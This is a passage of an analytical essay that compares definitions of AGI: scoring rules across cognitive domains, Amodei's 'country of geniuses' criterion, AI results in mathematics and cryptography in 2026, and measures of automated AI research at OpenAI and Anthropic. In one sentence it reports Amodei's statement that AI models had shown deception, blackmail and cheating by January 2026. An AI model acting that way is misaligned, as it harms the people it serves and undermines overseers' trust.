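The minimum is the rule that matches "all abilities", because it reaches a given level only when every ability does. The geometric mean is also zero when any ability is zero, but it rises to 63 per cent once the system has one per cent of human memory, even though so little memory would be almost useless.

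Hendrycks's domain scores are capped at 100 per cent, so superhuman mathematics can't make up for poor memory, and the average reaches 100 only if every domain does. His threshold for AGI is therefore also an "all" standard. The average and the minimum score give different estimates of how far away that threshold is. A straight line through the averages for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, reaches 100 per cent in early 2029. The minimum was zero for both models, so a line through it never rises. Two points are a poor basis for a forecast, but a longer series of averages could mislead in the same way if the gains still came from the easy domains.

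The minimum has a practical drawback, which Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, raises: it registers no progress except in the weakest domain. GPT-5 was plainly more capable than GPT-4, yet both score zero. Fourati proposes a compromise based on the generalised mean of the domain scores s₁ to s₁₀:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

The number p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the average, as p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean. As p falls without limit it approaches the minimum. Fourati calculates M(p) for the whole range from −1 to 1 and takes the average of the results. On this "coherence" score GPT-4 falls from 27 to 7 per cent, and GPT-5 from 58 to 24. (The starting figure for GPT-5 is 58 because it comes from the first version of Hendrycks's paper.)

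Fourati's score reveals a missing ability better than the average does, but it does not strictly require all abilities. The system with no memory and perfect scores elsewhere would still get about 38 per cent. The measure is also extremely sensitive to changes near zero. If only GPT-5's memory storage score changed, rising from 0 to 30 per cent, its average would rise by three points, but its coherence score would more than double, to about 55 per cent. Fourati takes the jump as a sign of how much a bottleneck matters. It may equally be a product of the formula, because there is no evidence in the tests that this gain in memory matters ten times as much as its effect on the average suggests.

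Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18 and 10 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. As evidence for the measure, Fourati observes that GPT-5's 24 per cent is closer to those results than 58 per cent is. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no common scale, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have changed how close the scores were.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) comes closer to strictly requiring all abilities. It groups tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and scores a system by its worst result in each family. Each level sets a minimum score for every family, with no averaging. But the level for AGI also requires sustained, autonomous self-improvement. Most people cannot demonstrate this in the sense the paper intends, and Hassabis's definition doesn't mention it.

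All of these rules depend on how the designers divided up the mind. Hendrycks and his co-authors weighted the ten domains equally to favour breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. If memory storage counted for 30 per cent of the total and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44 instead of 57. If the paper had treated storage and retrieval as a single memory domain, GPT-5 would score 61, and its lowest domain score would rise from 0 to 20 per cent. So even the minimum, which uses no weights, can hide a missing ability when it is grouped with one the system has. A full profile with narrow categories is the best protection against this, and a forecaster who wants a single number should at least say which rule produced it.

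### Whether human tests work on machines

Tests made for people may not measure the same thing in an AI. An IQ test takes an hour or two and samples a tiny part of what someone can do, but human abilities are correlated, so a person's score helps predict how well they would do on untested tasks. A language model, however, might have learned the tested tasks from its training data and be unable to do similar ones.

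In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) examined whether models' scores on different tests are correlated in the way people's are. In people, a single underlying factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation across a set of mental tests. Across 19 language models with results on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, one factor accounted for 90 per cent. On that evidence, models have more general intelligence than people do, in the psychologists' sense of the term.

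Krakauer also gives a less flattering explanation for the correlation between test scores. The people who take an IQ test are separate individuals, whereas developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, train it on much the same internet text as its rivals, and know which benchmarks it will face. Later models therefore tend to do better than earlier ones across the tests, which produces a strong correlation whether or not a common ability underlies the scores. Krakauer also cites a 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who found a general factor of about 66 per cent across 591 models and concluded that the tests showed acquired knowledge and skill but gave little evidence of the ability to reason about new problems.

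The factor also seems to have weakened. On a set of four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 per cent among those released from September 2024, when developers began to train models for reasoning. The later group had only four models, so the drop could be due to chance. If the drop is real, a model's score in one domain has become a worse guide to its other abilities, and testers need to check each one directly.

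Defenders of the frameworks can reply that they test abilities directly. Hendrycks and his co-authors test narrow abilities one by one, and Burnell and colleagues are interested in what a system can accomplish, however it does so. A model that can reliably summarise a film it saw last week has passed that test, whether or not it remembers films the way people do. This reply works for the tasks tested, but it gives up the inference from a few tasks to wider ability that lets human tests be short. A short list of tasks can then no longer stand in for "all" cognitive abilities. Partly for this reason, DeepMind calls for many private tasks of varied form, which makes the evaluation slow and expensive.

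Tools make it harder still to tell which abilities a system has. *A Definition of AGI* uses the term "capability contortions" for cases where a strength compensates for a weakness. A model without long-term memory can reread everything relevant before each reply, and one with unreliable recall can search the web. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that rereading takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails on work that needs weeks of accumulated experience. Search finds facts in a database, but it doesn't let the model build up experience of its own.

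People also use tools such as diaries to help them remember, and few employers would mind. Judging what a system can do requires checking whether its substitute for a human ability works in the full range of situations where people use that ability. Many of the paper's memory questions, such as recalling a shopping list or an address mentioned earlier in the day, would be easy for a chatbot that saves notes. A stricter test would give the system several weeks of work and then ask about something that had not seemed worth writing down.

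Burnell and colleagues add that the human comparison group should have the same tools as the AI. This makes the comparison fairer, but the choice of tools can still decide the result. AGI Society reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software around it and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. A tester who counts that software as part of the system will find far fewer memory problems than one who tests the model without it.

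## Nobel-level ability across fields: Amodei's definition

Dario Amodei's definition of powerful AI does not require a profile of every mental faculty, but it adds conditions that tests of human cognition leave out, such as how many copies of the system can run at once. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024 on the good that AI could do, lists six properties:

- The system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across "most relevant fields", such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
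- It has every channel open to a person who works remotely, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. It uses them to order materials, direct experiments and give or take instructions, with more skill than the most capable people in the world.
- It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking for clarification when a smart employee would.
- It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
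- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, and it takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work independently on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular jobs.

Amodei uses "intelligence" to mean a general ability to solve problems, which includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. He allows for several interacting models instead of one. The list therefore covers most of what a definition of AGI has to specify, but it sets no explicit limit on cost. The closest requirement is that the machines used for training must be enough to run the millions of copies.

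Amodei dislikes the term "AGI" because he finds it imprecise and thinks it carries too much hype and science-fiction baggage. Besides "powerful AI", he suggests "Expert-Level Science and Engineering". Neither name is precise, and the longer one leaves out novel writing, so the precise definition has to come from his list of properties.

### From one genius to a country

Amodei sums up the six properties as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A single genius knows one or two fields well and follows a few lines of research at a time. A million copies of the AI running at ten times human speed would do as much thinking in an hour as ten million people, and could spread it over a million problems. Amodei repeats the definition word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on AI's dangers, where he imagines a country of 50 million people. Five million copies at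 ten times human speed would do as much thinking as that many people.

Amodei bases his argument that the number of researchers matters on biology, where he once worked. He estimates that the field makes about one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique such as gene editing or a better microscope, and that together these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. He thinks that many more talented researchers could raise that rate tenfold or more, because most of the discoveries don't depend on one another and people could pursue them in parallel. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

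Amodei also observes that the same few people often make several such discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because one famous discovery brings a scientist money, equipment and the best students, which all help with the next. Unlike 50 million people, 50 million copies of one model might all overlook the same thing, and extra copies would then add little on the problems where the first had failed. Amodei's specially trained groups would help only if the training made them think differently.

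### The case for this threshold

The best reason to adopt Amodei's definition is that he built it around consequences. In the 2026 essay, he calls powerful AI the level that "raises civilizational concerns". He asks readers to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when the country of geniuses appears in about 2027. The adviser would have to worry about what the country wanted, whether terrorists could use it, and whether a dictator or a company might use it to seize power. Even a peaceful country of geniuses could cause mass unemployment, and the speed of change might destabilise society in ways nobody had planned for.

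Amodei also uses the same level as the starting point for his account of AI's benefits. In the 2024 essay, he asks what could happen in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. His answers include the defeat of most diseases.

Under Hassabis's criterion, such a country might not count as AGI if its members lacked one human ability, such as a sense of rhythm, but the security adviser would still be worried. Amodei's conditions on autonomy, speed and numbers also matter to the adviser, because a brilliant model that answered one question an hour, and only when asked, would not upset the balance of power.

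The dangers may begin at different levels of AI ability, however. A terrorist who wants to make a pathogen needs only one patient expert in virology, and a single copy of a model could fill that role without skill in other fields. Employers could replace many office workers with systems far below a laureate's standard. Amodei reports that AI models had already shown deception, blackmail and cheating by January 2026. All the dangers on his list would be present by the time AI reached his threshold, so a government that waited until then to act on any of them would be too late for some.

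### Three meanings of "Nobel-level"

Amodei's comparison with Nobel Prize winners is about ability. Fortune (2026) instead described his imagined country as having the knowledge of 50 million laureates, most of which is already in a good library. "Nobel-level" ability can mean a laureate's skill at solving a problem that someone else has set, the ability to make a discovery worthy of the prize, or the judgement to choose the question that leads to one.

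The work of Shinya Yamanaka, who shared the 2012 Nobel Prize in medicine, shows the difference between solving a set problem, making a discovery and choosing what to study. He wanted to turn ordinary adult cells back into something like embryonic stem cells. His laboratory listed 24 genes that might do it, which can be combined in almost 17 million ways, and narrowed them to four by leaving out one at a time. A system with a laureate's skill at set problems could have devised that shortcut if given the question and the list. It would also have needed to produce living cells that behaved as predicted in order to make the discovery. Choosing the question would have meant deciding that reversing a cell's development was worth years of effort when many biologists doubted it was feasible.

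An AI could meet Amodei's main requirement, being "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner", with skill alone, and the same is true of his example of proving theorems. But he asks for more in the rest of the essay. He describes a "virtual biologist" that designs and runs experiments, invents new methods, and directs people as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students, a job that includes choosing which questions to study.

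Long before Amodei's definition, Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist and the chief executive of Sony AI, proposed building an AI that could make major biomedical discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, in *Artificial intelligence to win the Nobel Prize and beyond* (2016). *Nobel Turing Challenge* (Kitano, 2021) extended this goal to science in general and called for AI scientists to work autonomously, make major discoveries and win a Nobel Prize by 2050. Kitano uses the prize as a symbol of the level he has in mind, and he wants a continuous flow of discoveries rather than just one. He also requires the AI to choose its research topics strategically and to explain its methods and their value to others. In practice, he would consider the challenge met once the Nobel committee had reason to be unsure whether it might be honouring a human or an AI.

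Kitano's method for reaching this goal is in tension with his demand for strategic choice. He wants machines to generate and test as many hypotheses as possible, whether or not they look important, because he expects some to turn out to be. He answers the objection that asking the right question matters most in science by saying that AI researchers once thought brute force would never work for chess. He also concedes that science differs from chess and Go. Go has a finite number of possible positions, about 10^170, while the space of hypotheses may be infinite, and testing one often takes an experiment. If exhaustive search did work, a machine could make prize-worthy discoveries without being able to judge which questions were good.

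### Mathematics and cryptography

Amodei's list includes mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize. The nearest equivalent is the Fields Medal, which goes to mathematicians under 40. In the second half of 2026, AI systems proved results that would have made a mathematician famous.

In September an internal OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million award. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that such a flow can develop a singularity, a point at which the solution breaks down, within a finite time. The proof comes with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It uses an outside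 force that pushes on the fluid, which the prize problem allows if the force is mathematically smooth, according to Quanta Magazine.

This was also the closest thing so far to a small "country of geniuses." According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, that comes to 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work.

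How much people contributed is in dispute. In Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI has denied the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. If Buckmaster is right, the agents showed a laureate's technical skill but got an important idea from people. On 20 November, he and Alpöge released a stronger solution of their own, with heavy help from AI.

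OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, needed no such swarm. It consisted of hundreds of papers on open problems from most areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI had posed to its model. By OpenAI's count, 63 per cent of the 372 (about 234) were complete solutions, and another 27 per cent settled special cases. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and his co-authors consider normal for research mathematics. They rate at least three results as "Fields Medal level".

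One of the October results was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Human experts have since worked through the proof, and one called the implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

The full Riemann hypothesis implies that, for all but small x, a standard formula for the number of primes below x is off by at most √x · ln x / (8π). There are about 2.2 × 10^18 primes below 10^20, and the formula's error would be at most about 18 billion, so roughly the first half of the digits would be correct.

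Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann Hypothesis in November and released the proof on the 20th as 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper. Within a day, volunteers had compiled the code, confirmed that it proves the right statement, and run it through several independent proof checkers, two of which have themselves been mathematically proved reliable. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the result as correct.

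Alpöge has published an account of who did what. He chose the problem, which he had secretly planned to work on since his student days. He also found the approach, by combining two ideas from a simpler setting and guiding Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. The approach derives from a method Sergei Stepanov used for a version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method relies on multiplicity, the number of times a root counts, which is two for zero in x². Mathematicians detect multiplicity by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. To imitate multiplicity, Claude proposed a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another, and suggested how long the chain had to be. Alpöge had little mastery of this part of the subject, and he writes that Claude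 "far outpaced me near the finish line".

Three months earlier, someone at Anthropic had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but along the way it improved a bound on a related problem. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 per cent of the relevant zeros of Riemann's function lie where the hypothesis puts them, and Claude raised this to 67.2 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Alpöge may not deserve credit for the whole difference between August and November, because Anthropic's models may have improved in the meantime and OpenAI had published an argument in which Alpöge recognised a form of Stepanov's method.

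These results are part of a wider pattern. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Only about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

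AI is therefore at least as good as a Nobel laureate at solving set problems in mathematics. Its 9 per cent success rate on OpenAI's 4,000 problems does not count against this, because the best human mathematicians solve only a handful of well-known problems in a lifetime.

The case that AI has made prize-worthy discoveries is also strong, although it depends on what the prize is for. Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* reports that Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, looks for work that is useful, has a large impact and makes further understanding possible. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expects some to follow once people or other AI systems understand the new ideas. The Riemann proof is harder to learn from because an attempt to write it out in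 ordinary form ran to more than 250,000 pages. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, says it is too early to tell whether the ideas will be useful elsewhere.

The evidence is thinnest on AI's ability to choose questions. Every problem in djbinder's top 100 is there because mathematicians thought it worth discussing, and OpenAI chose the 4,000 that it gave its model. The solutions can still be original in how they reach an answer. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes two of them as "deeply creative", because they take a technique he had used himself and apply it to a pair of problems that "could not be farther apart". Claude's detour in August comes a little closer to finding a question, since nobody had asked it for the bound, but the bound was already a recognised target.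 Proving the Riemann hypothesis does not answer Hassabis's complaint that AI cannot pose something like it.

A smaller case, in cryptography, had a more practical result. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that even quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, each of which doubles the attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits would cut the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64. The attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. People had again chosen the target, but the result was immediately useful because nobody had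 deployed HAWK yet.

### Sciences that need experiments

Testing a theory in biology, unlike checking a proof, means waiting for cells to grow, and Amodei expects this to slow down even a country of geniuses. Suppose a project needs ten experiments on mice in sequence, each lasting three months and followed by two weeks of analysis. It takes almost 35 months. A system that thinks a hundred times faster than people would cut the twenty weeks of analysis to less than a day and a half, but the project would still take 30 months. Choosing better experiments would save more time. If the system could reach the answer in three experiments, it would finish in about nine months, so Nobel-level ability in the laboratory consists largely of choosing experiments well.

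The best-known AI achievement in this area is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Hassabis and John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. The committee honoured people who had chosen an old problem and built a narrow tool to solve it, so the award does not show that an AI can do what laureates do.

Other systems have carried out more of the research process. Kitano describes two robot scientists, Adam and Eve. Adam generated and tested its own hypotheses to identify which genes encode certain enzymes in yeast. Eve screened existing compounds and found that one developed against cancer might also work against malaria. Both worked with kinds of hypotheses that their designers had fixed in advance.

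Language models have made such systems more flexible. By October 2025, Scientific American reported, the chemist Gabe Gomes and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had built Coscientist, which plans complex chemical reactions and runs them on robotic equipment. One of his students complained that it had taken half an hour to work out a reaction's transition state, a problem that had taken Gomes more than a year as a graduate student. At Stanford University, James Zou's group gave a system a published paper on COVID-19 and the data behind it. The system found something that nobody had asked about and the paper had not explored: certain immune cells were more likely to swell as they died. This finding was still far short of Nobel-level work.

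Doug Downey and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tested 57 AI agents, which completed specific scientific tasks about 70 per cent of the time but whole projects only 1 per cent of the time. A whole project meant producing an idea, running an experiment, analysing the data and writing a full report. Compounding errors could explain this gap without any special inability to do science. An agent with a 70 per cent chance of getting each step right would complete a 13-step project about 1 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it would succeed about half the time. The results are also more than a year old and come from much weaker models than those that solved the mathematics problems, so they are a poor guide to what current systems could do in a laboratory.

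Better reasoning might not help much in some parts of physics. Amodei's example is particle physics, which has many ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that a superintelligence would do drastically better there, except by getting a larger accelerator built sooner. If an AI made no breakthrough in particle physics, a tester could not tell whether it was below Nobel level or lacked data, as human physicists do.

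### "Most relevant fields"

Amodei names five fields and ends the list with "etc." A system that outperformed the best people only in mathematics, programming and engineering would pass in three of the five, a majority, but in only three of eight if the list also included physics, chemistry and economics.

The word "relevant" does not settle which fields count, because Amodei does not specify what they must be relevant to. The benefits he hopes for are largely medical, so a system without Nobel-level biology would not begin the period in which he expects them, even if it excelled at mathematics. A system that excelled at programming and biology could be dangerous enough to cause alarm even if it wrote dull novels. Requiring a few specific fields would fit his reasons for the definition better than requiring a majority.

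The comparison with laureates is also loose. Only two of the five named fields, biology and writing, correspond to a Nobel Prize, and laureates don't share a single level of intelligence that a system could exceed. The prize rewards a person's best work, which may owe something to luck. One of Kitano's examples is the discovery of plastics that conduct electricity, which began when an intern used far too much of a chemical by mistake. A system could be better than most laureates at every task in their normal week and still go years without making a Nobel-level discovery.

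Actual prizes would be no better as a test, because they often come decades after the work. Peyton Rous discovered a virus that causes cancer in chickens in 1911 and received the prize in 1966. Peter Higgs waited from 1964 to 2013. The prize for AlphaFold came after four years, which was exceptionally quick. Scientific American says the present rules admit only living people, organisations and institutions, so an AI cannot win. Judges would therefore have to guess which recent results deserve a prize, and in biology and physics their guesses would be less reliable than a proof checker's results in mathematics.

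An AI may also reach the level in mathematics long before it does so in other fields. Williams suggests that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract work such as mathematics and coding, and imagines a model that can do this but struggles to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Although neither task belongs to a field with a Nobel Prize, such weaknesses matter under Amodei's definition. His second property covers everything a person can do through a computer, including communicating with people and making videos, and requires more skill at "all of these tasks" than the most capable humans have. Taken literally, this is a higher bar than the comparison with Nobel Prize winners, and a model that struggled to produce a podcast would not meet it.

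## AI that can do AI research: the automation threshold

The research-automation criterion requires only that a model be good at building other models. Such a model might still struggle to produce a podcast. Forecasters watch this ability because AI research produces better AI, so a system that could do it might lead to all the other thresholds being reached sooner.

Eli Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in 2025. He describes the feedback loop in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI systems speed up research, the research produces more capable systems, and those systems speed up research further. Going from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year.

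Suppose that, at the pace of human researchers, it would take five years to get from automated AI research to AI that matches top experts at everything. If automation made progress ten times as fast, it would take six months. Few governments can pass a law on a new technology in that time, let alone set up an agency to enforce it, so they would have to do most of their preparation before AI research is automated. The actual speedup is uncertain, because research also takes good judgement about what to try and a lot of computing power for experiments.

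Sarma and colleagues call the acceleration of AI research by AI the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. They suggest that planners who expect a long wait should reconsider if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. They also want laboratories to track the automated share in a standard way, because outsiders could only infer it from indirect signs. Their threshold leaves open what "half of AI research" means, and companies and forecasters have given different answers.

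### What counts as automated

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets out a sequence of five milestones. OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) describes two targets the company set itself. Anthropic sets a threshold with two conditions in the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safety measures to what its models can do. The table gives these conditions as summarised in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

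| Milestone | Set by | What counts as reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research intern | OpenAI | Carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days |
| Dramatically accelerated progress | Anthropic | Capabilities improve, or the company expects them to, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause |
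| Automated Coder (AC) | AI Futures Project | The leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI | Advances research on deep learning and on alignment (making AI do what people intend) under human supervision |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI Futures Project | Chooses and learns from experiments as well as the best human researcher, and can do all AI research without people |
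| Superintelligent AI Researcher | AI Futures Project | Exceeds a company's best researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the median one |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI Futures Project | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | AI Futures Project | Exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

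The research-automation criterion corresponds to the Superhuman AI Researcher. An Automated Coder would write all the software, but people would still decide what to study. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028, but that system would work under supervision, so it would not fully automate research either.

The AC definition depends on a choice between keeping the AI and keeping the human programmers. No company is likely to face that choice, so nobody will see the milestone pass. The definition can also give odd results. Suppose AI makes a company's programmers 50 times faster but cannot write one essential part of the software. The company would keep the programmers, because losing them would stop its work, whereas losing the AI would only make it much slower. The AI would therefore not count as an Automated Coder, even though almost all the effect on the speed of research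 had already happened.

Anthropic's threshold depends only on how fast progress is and what causes it. A company could reach it while people still made every important decision. A company whose research was done entirely by AI might still not reach it if it had too few chips to run the experiments.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, also grades AI by speed, on a scale that ends in full automation of AI research. Anyone using such a scale needs to distinguish how much AI multiplies researchers' labour from how much faster AI improves as a result. The second number is usually much smaller, for reasons discussed below with Anthropic's figures.

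### Tasks that OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI says it reached its research-intern target in September 2026. Sam Altman had set that deadline in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. eWeek points out that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full workday to the count.

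OpenAI also sorted the agents' output into six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in every phase between January and August, notably in technical help and in monitoring training runs. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output.

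OpenAI estimates how often agents succeed by having an AI classifier judge the tasks that researchers gave them. It groups the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed and excludes those with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), dated 18 November, revised the method and extended the results to October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 per cent.

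OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate to agents, and the company warns that their choices may have changed, so success rates may not be comparable over time. If by October the researchers had learned which tasks agents often fail at and kept those for themselves, the success rate would have risen even if the agents had not improved. If they had instead delegated more ambitious tasks, the success rate understates how much the agents improved. The second explanation seems likelier, because the September report found that researchers delegated longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on.

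Length is only part of what makes a task hard for an agent. If four-to-eight-hour tasks were each like two shorter ones in a row, with independent chances of failure, agents would complete 21 per cent of them (0.46 × 0.46), but they complete considerably more. The kind of work matters more than length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that "humans are still central to AI development".

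These results make the research-intern claim look less impressive. OpenAI's definition covers tasks that would take a person a few days, yet agents working alone finish only about a third of those that would take a day or less. OpenAI can still say it met the target, because the definition allows for human direction and sets no success rate. In the six months before the September report, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, which is probably similar to how human interns are supervised.

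### Speedups that people report and speedups that others measure

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and the simplest way to estimate it is to ask them. In Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, the figure rose from 1.25x to about 4x in the seven months to April 2026. Cotra writes that by November, employees were informally reporting about 12x from the company's internal models.

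People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their own work. In an experiment published in 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers work on real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them 20 per cent faster. The models were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge AI's effect on their speed, since the error came from them and not from the models.

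METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) presents newer data on how much AI speeds up developers. The estimates ranged from 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR thinks they are too low because programmers who expected AI to help them a lot were less likely to volunteer for an experiment that required doing some work without it. The sample therefore contained too many of the programmers AI helped least. This problem gets worse as AI improves, and soon the only willing volunteers may be programmers who have no use for AI.

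Surveys avoid that problem but have others. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and their framing, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. It is also unclear what counts as a speedup. An engineer who uses AI to build a chart in one hour instead of ten may report a tenfold gain, even though nobody would have made the chart without AI.

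OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher would trade away 30 per cent of the team's computing power or 40 per cent of its headcount. If 40 per cent is the most they would give up, then 60 people with agents are as productive as 100 without them, an uplift of 100/60, or about 1.7x. This is well short of the AC definition, which requires that a company be willing to give up all of its software engineers to keep its agents. The comparison is imperfect because the question was hypothetical and OpenAI's research staff are not all programmers.

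A direct comparison of people and agents gave an even more modest result. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, and by March 2026 the record was under 86 seconds. After interviewing two prolific contributors, METR estimated that each further 1 per cent reduction in the time costs about $2,500 in human labour. It then had agents try to improve the record-holding program. Agents using older models only chased random variation in the timings. Those using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains, but made them early. Beyond a budget of at most $3,000, people would have achieved more for the same money, and $3,000 of human labour buys only about a 1.2 per cent improvement.

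The contest tested agents working alone, while the surveys covered people working with agents, so both results could be right. An assistant that runs out of ideas after a day can't replace a researcher, but it might still save a lot of time for one who has plenty of ideas.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Another approach is to measure whether researchers' models improve faster, regardless of how the researchers spend their time. METR tried this at Anthropic, with access that outsiders rarely get. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the design. METR staff, who took no payment, worked at the company for eleven weeks from 12 August 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

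One analysis measured progress using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With other developers' models included, the figure dropped to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR's tentative guess is that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, making progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

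Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that its researchers found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

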